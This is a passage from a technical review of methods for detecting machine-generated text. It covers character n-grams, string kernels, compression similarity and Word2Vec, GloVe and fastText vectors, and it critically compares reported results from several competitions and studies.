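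Developers usually limit the features further by dropping n-grams that occur in only a few texts or by keeping a fixed number of the most frequent ones. Anabtawi (2026), in *AnonAI at AbjadGenEval Shared Task*, kept only 500 character n-grams of lengths two to four for a detector of machine-generated Urdu. Characters suit Urdu because its writers don't always put spaces between words, which makes word counting unreliable. Using these n-grams and four style features, such as the share of punctuation, a linear SVM reached an F1 of 0.878 on a dataset of 6,800 texts. The paper's conclusion gives 98%, but its abstract and results table both give 0.878. Anabtawi didn't try word counts, so we can't tell from the score whether characters were the better choice.

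Hashing limits the number of features without storing a vocabulary. A fixed formula converts each n-gram into a position between 1 and, for example, 262,144, and the software adds one to the count at that position. Memory use stays the same no matter how many different n-grams appear. But unrelated n-grams sometimes get the same position and share a weight, and the developer can no longer look up which n-gram led the detector to flag a text.

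### String kernels

A string kernel avoids the feature table altogether. It is a function that takes two texts and returns a number for how similar they are, based on the n-grams they share. The simplest version, as Preda, Cercel and colleagues (2023) describe it in *UPB at IberLEF-2023 AuTexTification*, counts shared n-grams and ignores repeats:

K(*s*, *t*) = number of distinct n-grams that occur in both *s* and *t*

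The phrase "icy road" contains the 3-grams icy, cy_, y_r, _ro, roa and oad, and "dry road" contains dry, ry_, y_r, _ro, roa and oad. They share four, so K = 4. Long texts share many n-grams just because they are long, so developers often divide K by √(K(*s*, *s*) · K(*t*, *t*)). Here that is √(6 · 6) = 6, so the similarity becomes 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

An SVM can work directly with these similarities. To score a new text *t*, it compares *t* with the training texts *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on:

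*z* = *b* + Σ *a*ᵢ · K(*s*ᵢ, *t*)

Training makes *a*ᵢ positive for machine texts near the boundary between the classes, negative for human texts near it, and zero for the rest. A new text therefore scores high if it shares more n-grams with the machine texts near the boundary than with the human ones.

An SVM with this string kernel gives the same result as a linear SVM on a table where each text's row has a 1 for every n-gram it contains and a 0 for every other n-gram. The unnormalised kernel multiplies the matching entries in two texts' rows and adds the products. String kernels therefore add no information to character n-grams. They let the developer use every n-gram without a cut-off, but training may require comparing every pair of texts.

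String kernels have worked well on two related tasks that, like detection, depend on style. *Can string kernels pass the test of time in Native Language Identification?* (2017) cites a string-kernel system that came first overall in PAN's 2012 competition in authorship attribution (working out who wrote a text). It also cites state-of-the-art results in identifying a writer's native language from their English.

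The Preda team tried the method on machine-generated text in 2023, using an SVM and n-grams of three to five characters. The kernel compares texts in pairs, and their English training set of 33,845 texts has about 573 million pairs, so they tested it on only a few thousand texts. They published no score for it and entered the competition with transformers instead.

Even if the team had published a score, we could have learned little from it about character n-grams, because of how they prepared the text. They removed punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "were"), lowercased everything, and stemmed the words, or cut off their endings. "The drivers were stopping because it snowed." would become roughly "driver stop snow". The full stop and all the endings are gone, and the 3-gram "r_s" now joins two words that weren't next to each other. This preparation makes sense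 for sorting texts by topic, but for detection it discards most of what distinguishes character n-grams from word counts.

### Similarity by compression

Compression programs also learn which characters tend to follow which. PPM (prediction by partial matching) reads a text one character at a time and records which characters have followed each short context so far. PPMd is a widely used version.

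If the program has read "th" ten times and "e" came next in eight of them, it gives "e" a probability of about 0.8 the next time it reads "th". Storing a character of probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so an "e" here takes about 0.3 bits. If the next character has never followed "th", the program stores an escape code and tries again with the shorter context "h". Each fallback adds bits, so text compresses to a smaller file when it mostly repeats patterns the program has already read.

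To compare two texts *x* and *y*, a developer compresses each one alone and then both joined together as *xy*. If C is the compressed size, the compression-based cosine is a measure of how different the texts are:

D(*x*, *y*) = 1 − [C(*x*) + C(*y*) − C(*xy*)] / √(C(*x*) · C(*y*))

The part in square brackets is the number of bytes saved by compressing the texts together. If *x* compresses to 800 bytes, *y* to 900 and *xy* to 1,500, the saving is 200 bytes and D is 0.76. If *y* shared more of the patterns in *x*, the joined file might compress to only 1,300 bytes, and D would fall to 0.53.

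The method needs no vocabulary, cut-off or choice of classifier, and it adapts to any language. But a shared name saves bytes in the same way as a shared habit of style, and the method uses no labelled examples to learn which savings matter. In PAN's 2026 task, the organisers' PPMd baseline had a mean validation score of 0.786, against 0.978 for their SVM on TF-IDF features.

Developers can also use compressed sizes as features for a classifier trained on labelled texts. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) does this with gradient-boosted trees. The features include how much worse a text compresses after its words are shuffled, how evenly characters and words are distributed, and how far apart repeated words are. The classifier reached an accuracy of 0.93, with an F1 of 0.96 on machine texts and 0.80 on human texts.

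That accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The three figures are consistent only if the test set had roughly four to six machine texts for every human one, so a detector that labelled every text "machine" would have had an accuracy of about 0.80 to 0.87. The features also include word statistics, so the score can't be attributed to compression alone.

### Results from competitions and tweets

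AuTexTification, a 2023 competition on English and Spanish texts, included a baseline built partly on character n-grams (Sarvazyan, González et al., 2023, *Overview of AuTexTification at IberLEF 2023*). The machine texts came from three BLOOM models and three GPT-3 models, so the results are dated, but the design was careful. The organisers cut each human text in two, had a model continue the first part, and used the original second part as the matching human text. They trimmed both to about the same length and removed double spaces, repeated line breaks and special symbols so that detectors could not rely on them.

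For the human-or-machine task, entrants trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, and the organisers tested them on reviews and news. A second task, naming which of the six models wrote a text, used the same genres in training and testing. The n-gram baseline was a logistic regression on single words, word pairs and character n-grams of lengths two to six, limited to the 5,000 most frequent. The organisers' other baselines included a pretrained transformer that they fine-tuned, DeBERTaV3 for English and RoBERTa-BNE for Spanish. The scores are macro F1, in per cent:

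| Task | N-grams | Transformer | Best entry | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or machine, English | 65.78 | 57.10 | 80.91 | 50.00 |
| Human or machine, Spanish | 62.40 | 68.52 | 70.77 | 50.00 |
| Which of six models, English | 39.98 | 60.42 | 62.50 | 16.66 |
| Which of six models, Spanish | 45.31 | 61.34 | 65.37 | 16.66 |

In English, the n-gram baseline beat the transformer by almost nine points on new genres and outscored 49 of the 71 submitted runs. The Preda team's ensemble of transformers scored 66.63, less than one point above the n-gram baseline. One of the team's single models scored 93.30 on held-out texts from the training genres but 65.53 on the new ones, so its low score came from the change of genre rather than a weak model.

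The transformer did better in the other three rows, so the English result doesn't show that n-grams usually generalise better to new genres. It also doesn't show how much characters contributed, because the baseline combined them with words in one representation and Sarvazyan and colleagues did not report results for each separately.

SemEval-2024 Task 8, another competition, gives a more discouraging result for characters. Stuhlinger and Winkler (2024), in *TueCICL at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, expected style to matter more than meaning, and so trained an LSTM on characters. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. They compared it with an LSTM that reads Word2Vec word vectors and with a small network on 66 linguistic features plus a measure of how predictable GPT-2 finds the text. These are the accuracies:

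| System | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Character LSTM | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Word2Vec LSTM | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Linguistic features | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Organisers' transformer | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The character model was the best of the four on the development set but the worst on the test set, where it placed 127th of 137. Stuhlinger and Winkler had chosen it as their official entry because of its development score. They suspect that the change of genre caused the drop, since the human texts in the test set were all student essays, while the development set covered several genres. In a second task, finding the point where a human text turns into a machine-written one, the character model again did worse than the Word2Vec model, with an average error of 45.8 against 38.4.

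An LSTM can memorise patterns much longer than the five characters of a 5-gram, and this one had to learn English spelling from the detection data alone. Stuhlinger and Winkler had also lowercased the text and replaced all punctuation marks with one symbol, all numerals with another, and all spaces and line breaks with a third. The input therefore showed where punctuation occurred, but not whether it was a comma or a question mark. Their result is a reason for caution about character models trained from scratch, but it is weak evidence about n-gram counts.

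Short texts ought to favour characters, because a tweet contains few words but a couple of hundred characters. Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2020), in *TweepFake*, tested this on 25,572 tweets, half of them by 17 people and half by 23 bots that imitated them. Only about 29% of the bot tweets came from GPT-2. Most of the rest came from older techniques, such as recurrent networks and Markov chains, which choose each word from the one before it. The table gives the accuracies of five of their thirteen detectors:

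| Representation and classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF word counts, SVM | 0.811 |
| Characters, recurrent network | 0.830 |
| Frozen BERT vectors, SVM | 0.842 |
| Characters, convolutional network | 0.851 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.896 |

The convolutional network works much like character n-grams. Each filter covers three, four or five neighbouring characters, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest match in the tweet. In effect, it learns which short character sequences to detect and treats similar ones alike. It beat word counts by four points without any outside data.

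Differences in how the text was prepared may explain part of this gap. For the word counts, Fagni and colleagues deleted hashtags and replaced every link and user name with a placeholder. They describe no such step for the character networks, which may have learned from the links and hashtags. All the detectors had trouble with GPT-2's tweets. The recurrent character network caught more of them than any other detector, including the fine-tuned transformers, but it also mislabelled about a quarter of the human tweets.

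### Characters against words on the same texts

None of these results shows whether it is better to count characters or words. That takes a test that uses the same texts and classifier and changes only the representation. *SnapJudge* trains one logistic regression on character 3- to 5-grams, one on single words and word pairs, and one on style statistics, all on the same examples. It does this separately for proofs and for prose. Such comparisons are rare, even among studies from 2025 and 2026.

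Word counts and character n-grams may well score about the same on easy tests, because character n-grams already include the shortest common words and cover longer ones in pieces. For example, "the" with its surrounding spaces is a character 5-gram. Harder tests, with new genres or edited text, would be more likely to show a difference, and direct comparisons are most needed on those tests.

There is better evidence that punctuation adds something to words. Larson (2025), in *Generative AI Detection Using Simple Feature Selection and SVM*, tried up to 1,000 words and word pairs and varying numbers of the 153 punctuation patterns in PAN's 2025 data, and kept only 55 features. Forty were common words and word pairs, such as "the", "his" and "of the". Fifteen were punctuation marks and short runs of them, such as a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark. The mean validation scores were:

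| Features | Mean score |
|---|---|
| 15 punctuation features | 0.850 |
| 40 words and word pairs | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.949 |

The 40 words are nearly all stopwords, which the Preda team deleted. Punctuation alone labelled about 82% of the texts correctly, compared with about 71% for always answering "machine". But on the competition's test set, the combined detector's mean score fell to 0.814, below the 0.856 of the organisers' TF-IDF baseline. It also flagged a third of the human texts as machine-written. Larson doesn't report separate test scores for words and punctuation, so it is unclear which failed.

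### When formatting gives the answer away

The main weakness of character features is that they can pick up a publisher's house style. Larson's punctuation list includes a full stop and a comma, each followed by a single closing quotation mark, which is how many British publishers print dialogue. PAN's human fiction is from the nineteenth century, so a detector that treats these marks as signs of human writing may have learned the house style of Victorian publishers, which would not help it classify a blog post.

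Similar traces get into a corpus whenever human and machine texts are collected or processed differently. Word processors turn straight quotation marks into curly ones, so their shape depends more on the software than on the writer. PDF conversion leaves stray line breaks, as it did in the human abstracts added for M4GT-Bench. A program that reads a web page in the wrong encoding turns every curly apostrophe into the three characters "â€™". If this happens only to the human half of a corpus, that 3-gram will identify human texts almost perfectly. A word counter that ignores punctuation misses most of these traces, while a character n-gram detector has a separate feature for each.

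*SV-Detect* (2026) trained a logistic regression on a fixed list of surface patterns, including em dashes, curly quotation marks, spaces before full stops, and the single-character ellipsis as opposed to three dots. ROC-AUC was 0.76 to 0.82 on the MIRAGE benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL. These scores don't reflect typography alone, because the list also included text length, favourite chatbot words such as "showcase", and capital letters in the middle of words. Chatbots don't produce such capitals unprompted, and the study describes them as a trace of attempts to fool detectors. The study's main detector, which uses a language model's internal activity, scored 9 to 12 points higher on DetectRL and 13 to 24 points higher on MIRAGE.

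Language models have recognisable habits beneath the formatting. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* removed punctuation, markdown and extra white space from chatbot answers, and even shuffled the words. Its classifier could still identify which model had written an answer, mostly from the choice of words. The classifier was telling models apart from each other, not from people, but the result suggests that a developer can strip out suspicious formatting and still have plenty of useful signal.

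It is harder to decide whether a detector should use typos. Ichim and Năstase (2025), in *On Improving the Efficiency of AI-Generated Text Detection*, corrected the spelling in a corpus of almost 600,000 texts before training any detectors. They argued that a classifier could exploit typos because language models rarely make them, and that typos fill a TF-IDF vocabulary with near-duplicates of the same word. The vocabulary problem is less serious for character n-grams, since a misspelled word still shares many of its n-grams with the correct one. Typos are also a real difference between people and models, unlike broken apostrophes. But a detector that relies on them will tend to mislabel text by careful writers and anyone with a spell-checker, and a user can evade it by asking the chatbot for a few mistakes.

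A reasonable rule is to standardise formatting that is set by software and keep the punctuation the writer chose. This means converting all quotation marks and ellipses to one form, repairing the encoding and joining broken lines, but leaving commas, dashes and question marks alone. An easy check is to train the detector with and without this cleaning. If the score falls sharply after cleaning, the detector was relying mostly on formatting.

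### Look-alike characters

Cleaning also matters when someone is trying to evade detection. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different character code, so swapping one for the other changes every n-gram that contains the swapped letter. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (Liyanage, Buscaldi and Nazarenko, 2022) cites earlier tests in which look-alikes and misspellings drastically cut the recall of a RoBERTa detector.

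Short n-grams are more likely than long words to stay intact after such swaps. At the 15% swap rate of PAN's 2024 disguise, a 3-gram has a 61% chance (0.85³) of staying intact and a 5-gram has a 44% chance, compared with about 20% for a ten-letter word. A fixed vocabulary leaves out the altered n-grams, while hashing adds them to the counts of unrelated n-grams, which creates noise.

Mapping look-alike letters back to ordinary ones before counting restores the original n-grams, so the classification is based on the writing. This is safer than adding disguised machine texts to the training data. A classifier trained on those texts would soon learn to treat a Cyrillic letter inside an English word as a sign of machine authorship, and it would then be likely to flag a person who typed one by accident on a bilingual keyboard.

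## Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText vectors

Word counts treat any two different words as unrelated, so "stated" is no closer to "said" than it is to "icy". Character n-grams connect two words only if they share letters. A static word embedding gives each word a fixed vector, usually of 50 to 300 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (2025) calls Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText static because each word in the vocabulary has a single vector. For example, "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan".

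Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText give similar words similar vectors, which helps with many tasks. This can make detection harder, because detection often depends on which of two similar words the writer chose. How much harder depends on whether the classifier receives only an average of the word vectors or reads them in sequence.

### How training produces the vectors

Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) introduced Word2Vec in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. Its two versions both move a window along a large collection of text and learn by predicting words, so they need no labelled data.

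Skip-gram predicts the neighbours of a word from the word itself. In "The bus was late because the road was icy", with a window of two words on each side, "late" has to predict "bus", "was", "because" and "the". For a corpus of *T* words and a window of *c* words on each side, training maximises

(1/*T*) Σₜ Σⱼ ln P(*w*ₜ₊ⱼ | *w*ₜ), with *j* running from −*c* to *c* and skipping 0

Every word has two vectors, *e* for when it is in the middle of the window and *u* for when it is a neighbour. The probability of the neighbour *o* given the middle word *m* is

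P(*o* | *m*) = exp(*u*(*o*) · *e*(*m*)) / Σᵥ exp(*u*(*v*) · *e*(*m*))

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the products. The sum at the bottom runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes each step slow. Later that year, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues described a shortcut called negative sampling in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. For each real neighbour, the software draws a few random words *k* and maximises

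ln σ(*u*(*o*) · *e*(*m*)) + Σₖ ln σ(−*u*(*k*) · *e*(*m*))

where σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a total into a score. Each step moves the vector of "late" towards those of its real neighbours and away from those of the random words. "Said" and "stated" both occur next to names and quotations, so training moves their vectors in the same directions and they end up close together.

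CBOW (continuous bag of words) does the reverse, predicting a word from the combined vectors of its neighbours, four on each side in the original design. It is called a bag of words because the order of the neighbours makes no difference.

GloVe starts by counting. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first go through the whole corpus and record how often each word *j* occurs near each word *i*, with distant neighbours counting for less. They then choose the vectors that minimise

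Σ f(*X*ᵢⱼ) · (*e*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ − ln *X*ᵢⱼ)²

where *X*ᵢⱼ is the count, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are constants for the two words. The function f is (*x*/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 for the rest, so a pair that occurs together ten times gets a weight of only 0.18. *Text-ADBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding unusual texts, describes GloVe as adding statistics from the whole corpus to Word2Vec's local windows. "Said" is much more common than "stated", but the constant *a*ᵢ can absorb most of that difference, and developers normally throw the constants away.

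fastText builds its vectors from pieces of words. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2017), Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues kept the skip-gram objective but made each word's vector the sum of vectors for its character n-grams, three to six characters long, plus one for the word as a whole. Angle brackets mark the beginning and end of the word, so "icy" consists of <ic, icy, cy>, <icy, icy> and <icy>.

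The three methods differ in how they handle words that never occurred in training. Word2Vec and GloVe have no vectors for them, so developers usually skip such words or give them a placeholder. fastText adds up the vectors of their character n-grams. "Recieve" and "receive" have 22 n-grams each and share four, so the misspelling gets a vector that has something in common with the correct one. This is useful in a search engine but has a drawback in a detector, because typos are a sign of a human writer and fastText makes them look more like correctly spelled words.

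### From word vectors to one text vector

Logistic regression needs a list of the same length for every text, but a 50-word text has 50 word vectors and a 500-word text has 500. Pooling solves this. *Text-ADBench* treats pooling as a separate choice from the embedding model, and tests 33 combinations of the two on each dataset. The usual choice is mean pooling, which adds the vectors of all *N* words and divides by *N*:

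*v*(*d*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *e*(*w*ᵢ)

Averaging the word vectors turns a text of any length into a fixed number of values, such as 300. Common words make up much of the average. Four of the nine words in the bus sentence are "the" or "was", so these two words account for 44% of the weight.

Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, reduce the influence of common words with smooth inverse frequency (SIF). They multiply each word's vector by

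*s*(*t*) = *a* / (*a* + q(*t*))

before averaging, where q(*t*) is the word's share of all words in a large corpus and *a* is a small constant such as 0.001. If "the" makes up 5% of the corpus, its multiplier is about 0.02. A word that makes up one millionth of the corpus has a multiplier of 0.999. They then find the direction that the text vectors have most in common and subtract each vector's component along it.

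SIF is designed to compare the meanings of sentences, so it almost removes stopwords such as "the", which add little meaning. It is less clear that a detector should use SIF, because nearly all of Larson's 40 most useful words and word pairs were stopwords.

### An averaged vector is a restricted word count

Mean pooling loses word order, and it also loses something that word counts keep. Suppose the word *t* makes up a share p(*t*) of a text. Grouping identical words turns the average into

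*v* = Σ p(*t*) · *e*(*t*)

A linear classifier with weights *w* and constant *b* then computes

*z* = *b* + *w* · *v* = *b* + Σ p(*t*) × (*e*(*t*) · *w*)

After training, *e*(*t*) · *w* is just one number for each word. The detector is therefore a bag-of-words classifier.

A classifier on averaged word vectors can set word weights less freely than an ordinary bag-of-words classifier. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, logistic regression on each word's share of the text can choose 30,000 weights independently. With 300-dimensional vectors, it chooses 300 numbers, which determine the weights of all 30,000 words. The bag-of-words classifier could copy any set of weights that the averaged vectors allow, but the reverse is not true.

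Words with similar vectors get similar weights. The weights of two words *s* and *t* differ by (*e*(*s*) − *e*(*t*)) · *w*, which is at most the distance between their vectors times the length of *w*. A very long *w* could offset a small distance, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages that.

In Lorenz's news data, people used the reporting verb "said" and models used "stated". Suppose a 100-word human article uses "said" three times and "stated" once, and a machine article of the same length does the reverse. In this example, "said" has the vector (0.80, 0.30), "stated" has the vector (0.78, 0.34), and all other words and the constant are ignored.

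A word-count classifier can give "said" a weight of −50 and "stated" a weight of 50. A standard penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which here is 5,000. With the same penalty, the best *w* for the averaged vectors is (−31.6, 63.2), which gives "said" a weight of −6.3 and "stated" a weight of −3.2.

| Classifier | Total *z*, human article | Total *z*, machine article | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
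| Word shares | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Averaged vectors | −0.22 | −0.16 | 0.06 |

Word shares produce scores of 0.27 and 0.73. Averaged vectors produce 0.445 and 0.461, so the preference for "said" or "stated" has nearly cancelled out. The averages reflect little more than the fact that both articles contain four reporting verbs. If the two vectors were identical, the gap would be zero. Widening the actual gap to 2.00 would require weights whose squares add up to 5,000,000, a thousand times the penalty.

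Real vectors have more dimensions, and some directions may separate formal words from casual ones, so the signal doesn't disappear entirely. Giving similar words similar weights can even help. If "emphasized" gets a positive weight, a similar word such as "underscored" probably gets one too, even if it never occurred in the labelled texts, whereas a classifier based on word counts would have to ignore it. This should help most when a developer has few labelled texts. It should matter less as the corpus grows and a word-count classifier can learn a good weight for each word directly.

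The same algebra shows why a linear classifier can't cancel SIF as it can cancel IDF. With SIF, the weight of a word becomes *s*(*t*) × (*e*(*t*) · *w*), and the classifier has no separate weight for "the" with which to undo a multiplier of 0.02. (Subtracting the common direction only changes which *w* the classifier can use, so the result is still a bag of words.)

The restriction goes away if the developer lets the word vectors change while the classifier trains. Training can then move the vectors for "said" and "stated" as far apart as needed to fit the labels.

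Averaged vectors also have trouble on tasks where meaning ought to matter more. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) tested several representations for finding texts that indicate a threat to life, and TF-IDF did better than GloVe and both versions of Word2Vec on the balanced datasets.

### Student essays: trained vectors, pretrained vectors and counts

A 2024 study in the journal *Applied Sciences* compared most of these representations on the DAIGT V2 corpus, which has 27,371 student essays and 17,497 machine-generated ones. The researchers removed eight faulty records and then dropped student essays at random until the classes were equal, which left 34,978 essays. They used 75% for training and the rest, about 8,745 essays, for testing. They trained the same four classifiers on each representation: logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM.

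The study tested three kinds of fastText vectors. Two were 300-dimensional vectors trained only on the training essays, one with skip-gram and the other with CBOW. The third came from a ready-made English model trained on Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The study doesn't describe how it combined word vectors into one vector per essay, but the usual method is averaging. It also tested two sentence encoders, MiniLM and a version of DistilBERT, which are transformers that turn a whole passage into one vector. Both were trained to give passages with similar meanings similar vectors.

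| Representation | Lowest accuracy, % | Highest accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | at least 97.72 | 99.05 |
| TF-IDF | at least 97.72 | 99.82 |
| fastText skip-gram, trained on the essays | at least 97.72 | 98.91 |
| fastText, pretrained | 89.88 | 97.42 |
| MiniLM sentence vectors | 95.06 | 96.47 |
| DistilBERT sentence vectors | 93.78 | 96.63 |

The CBOW vectors trained on the essays always scored at least 96.59%. With XGBoost, skip-gram came within 0.05 points of word counts, a difference of about four essays in the test set. So 300 numbers per essay can hold nearly all the information a classifier needs on this corpus. The skip-gram vectors also gave the best results for random forests and LightGBM.

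The ready-made vectors did much worse with logistic regression. Their accuracy was 89.88%, or roughly 885 mistakes, about nine times as many as with skip-gram vectors and XGBoost. In the worst case, a classifier using the ready-made vectors flagged 8.1% of student essays as machine-generated, while classifiers using any form of word count flagged less than 1%.

One possible reason is that the essays taught the other vectors something about authorship. If chatbots tend to use "crucial" and "emphasize" in the same sentences, skip-gram training on a mixture of student and machine essays moves those words closer together. Words that mark machine text would then have similar vectors, and giving them similar weights would be an advantage. A model trained on the web at large would have placed the same words according to how everyone uses them. The study didn't test this, and there is a simpler explanation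 for part of the gap. The same ready-made vectors reached at least 96.24% with XGBoost, so they did contain useful information that logistic regression, with its default penalty, failed to extract. (A later section looks at how the choice of classifier changes the ranking.)

Training vectors on the essays was practical here because the training set had more than nine million words. It would be a poor idea with a few hundred essays, as the section on small datasets explains.

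#### What the sentence encoders were given

The low scores of MiniLM and DistilBERT are weak evidence against transformers. Before computing any representation, the researchers lowercased the essays, deleted punctuation, digits and all words of one or two letters, and lemmatised the rest, which means replacing each word with its dictionary form. "The bus was late because the road was icy." becomes

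the bus be late because the road be icy

Word counts work well on text stripped of tenses, punctuation and common words such as "of" and "to". The encoders were trained on ordinary sentences that contain all of these, so the cleaned text was unlike anything in their training data. The cleaning also removed clues in grammar and punctuation that help distinguish human writing from machine-generated text.

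Length may also have been a problem. By default, this version of MiniLM processes only the first 256 word pieces of a text. After cleaning, student essays still averaged 404 words and machine essays 320, so unless the researchers split them, the encoder never processed their endings.

Raw word counts could also have had an unfair advantage because they reveal essay length. The longest machine essay had 764 words and the longest student essay had 1,611, so a classifier using raw counts can learn that very long essays come from students. Averaged vectors and length-normalised TF-IDF don't record length directly.

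#### Checking the 99.82%

The study's headline is the 99.82% for TF-IDF with logistic regression. The Matthews correlation offers a quick test of accuracy figures like this. If a test set has equal numbers of human and machine texts, the correlation should be close to

2 × accuracy − 1

The correlation equals 2 × accuracy − 1 if both classes have the same number of errors, and is slightly higher otherwise. For the ready-made fastText vectors with logistic regression, the formula gives 2 × 0.8988 − 1 = 0.7976, which is consistent with the study's reported 0.7983. An accuracy of 99.82% requires a correlation of at least 0.996, so anyone who repeats the experiment can check the headline result from the confusion matrix.

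There are reasons to doubt the 99.82% accuracy for TF-IDF. It means about 16 errors, while raw counts with the same classifier gave about 83 and a second version of TF-IDF gave about 89. The second version used settings that match scikit-learn's defaults, plus sublinear term frequency, which may have been the only difference between the two versions. It would be surprising if that alone multiplied the errors by more than five. The paper also wrongly calls XGBoost the best classifier for word counts, since its reported accuracy is 98.96% and logistic regression's is 99.05%.

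A misprint in one digit could explain the outlier, so it's safer to read the study as showing that word counts, in any form, reach about 99% on this corpus. That figure applies only to familiar topics, because the researchers made sure that every essay prompt appeared in both the training and the test data. The differences in computing time are easier to rely on. TF-IDF took a few seconds, fastText several minutes and the transformer vectors up to an hour.

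### Reading the vectors in order

A developer can avoid pooling the word vectors at the start by feeding them to a neural network one by one. This preserves word order and lets the network learn how to combine the vectors.

In a convolutional network (CNN) that reads words instead of characters, each filter has separate weights for each position it covers. A filter that covers two words computes

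*a*₁ · *e*(first word) + *a*₂ · *e*(second word)

This can give different results for "road icy" and "icy road" if *a*₁ and *a*₂ differ, whereas averaging the two word vectors gives the same result for both phrases.

An LSTM instead updates its memory *C* at each word *t*:

*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ × *C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ × *C̃*ₜ

The new material *C̃*ₜ depends on the current word vector and the network's previous output. The gates *f*ₜ and *i*ₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new material to add. When the network reaches "late" in the bus sentence, its memory can contain a trace of "bus". In "The road was late because the bus was icy", it would contain a trace of "road". A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) adds a second network that reads the text backwards.

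Taking word order into account doesn't solve the problem with synonyms. If the word vectors stay fixed, a filter's response to "stated" differs from its response to "said" by *a* · (*e*(stated) − *e*(said)), which is small because the two words have similar vectors. A network with several layers can amplify small differences, but it has to learn to do so from the labelled texts.

#### Fixed GloVe vectors on HC3

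*Robust and Efficient Detection of Large Language Model-Generated Text* (Mostafa, Ismail and Aref, 2026) combines a CNN with a BiLSTM. The detector cuts or pads each text to 300 words and looks up a fixed 100-dimensional GloVe vector for each word. A CNN with 128 filters, each five words wide, processes the sequence and keeps the larger of every two neighbouring outputs. A BiLSTM then processes the shortened sequence. Before the final layer, the detector adds handcrafted features such as sentence length, spelling errors and part-of-speech counts.

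They tested it on HC3, the corpus of human and ChatGPT answers, and swapped parts in and out:

| Input | Network | Accuracy, % | F1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted features only | none | 63.6 | 56.5 |
| GloVe | CNN and BiLSTM | 95.9 | 94.5 |
| GloVe | CNN and LSTM | 94.8 | 93.6 |
| GloVe | CNN and simple recurrent network | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| Word2Vec | CNN and BiLSTM | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| Word2Vec | CNN and LSTM | 93.0 | 91.7 |
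| Word2Vec | CNN and simple recurrent network | 86.4 | 80.1 |
| GloVe and handcrafted features | CNN and BiLSTM | 98.0 | 97.0 |

GloVe has higher accuracy than Word2Vec with every network Mostafa and colleagues tried. They conclude that GloVe is the better embedding because it represents meaning across the whole corpus. But they don't say which Word2Vec vectors they used, so the gap could come from a difference in training text or vector size.

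Some of the table's figures are also inconsistent, which makes it too unreliable to rank GloVe above Word2Vec. With the BiLSTM, GloVe leads by 3.3 points in accuracy but only 0.8 in F1. Word2Vec's reported precision and recall in that row, 93.17% and 94.23%, would imply an accuracy of about 96% if the test set had HC3's usual mix of human and machine answers. For a GRU (a simplified LSTM), the reported F1 of 92.56% is higher than both the precision and the recall. This is impossible because F1 is their harmonic mean, which would be 91.57%.

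The 63.6% accuracy for handcrafted features is also suspicious. Humans wrote 68.5% of the answers in HC3, so a detector that always answered "human" would have done better. Wang and colleagues had much better results with similar statistics on single sources in M4. The features range from small ratios to large counts, and a fault in how the network trained on them seems more likely than a complete lack of signal. They evidently carried some signal, because adding them to the GloVe network raised its accuracy by 2.1 points.

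The random split also made the test easier, because answers to the same question could land in both the training and the test data. Most of HC3 comes from Reddit and has three human answers to each question. Reddit supplies 88% of the human answers, so the overall false positive rate of 1% mostly reflects performance on Reddit. The full detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of human answers from Reddit, but 10% of human-written descriptions of computer-science concepts.

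These tests don't measure how much word order contributes. Doing so would require testing an average of the same GloVe vectors and a plain word count on the same split, and the study includes neither.

#### Changing the vectors and letting them learn

A cleaner way to compare vectors is to keep the network and change only its input. Tatavarthi, Abri and Attar, in *AI-Generated Text Detection and Source Identification* (2025), tested an LSTM with three inputs: Word2Vec, contextual vectors from BERT, and one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the word's position and 0s elsewhere. BERT performed best, with 97% accuracy.

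One-hot vectors may look like a hopeless baseline. But multiplying a one-hot vector by the network's input weights simply picks out one column of those weights, so the LSTM in effect learns its own vector for each word. The comparison is really between vectors learned for detection, fixed vectors learned from other text and vectors that change with the sentence. The result is dated, though. The machine texts were Wikipedia introductions by GPT-3 Curie, each prompted with the first seven words of the real introduction. (The next section takes up contextual vectors, including how GloVe compares on SemEval-2024 data.)

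In *AI Generated Text Detection*, Amangeldi, Alikhanov and colleagues (2026) also trained a network without pretrained vectors, a BiLSTM that learned 128 numbers for each of 30,000 words. They combined HC3 with the DAIGT V2 essays and first split the data at random, but found that even logistic regression scored too well because it could learn each topic's vocabulary. They then assigned each topic entirely to the training, validation or test set.

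| Detector | Accuracy, % | Human texts flagged, % | Machine texts missed, % | Time to label the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 82.87 | 16.9 | 17.9 | 0.01 s |
| Learned word vectors, BiLSTM | 88.86 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 1.21 s |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | 88.11 | 13.5 | 7.6 | 64.67 s |

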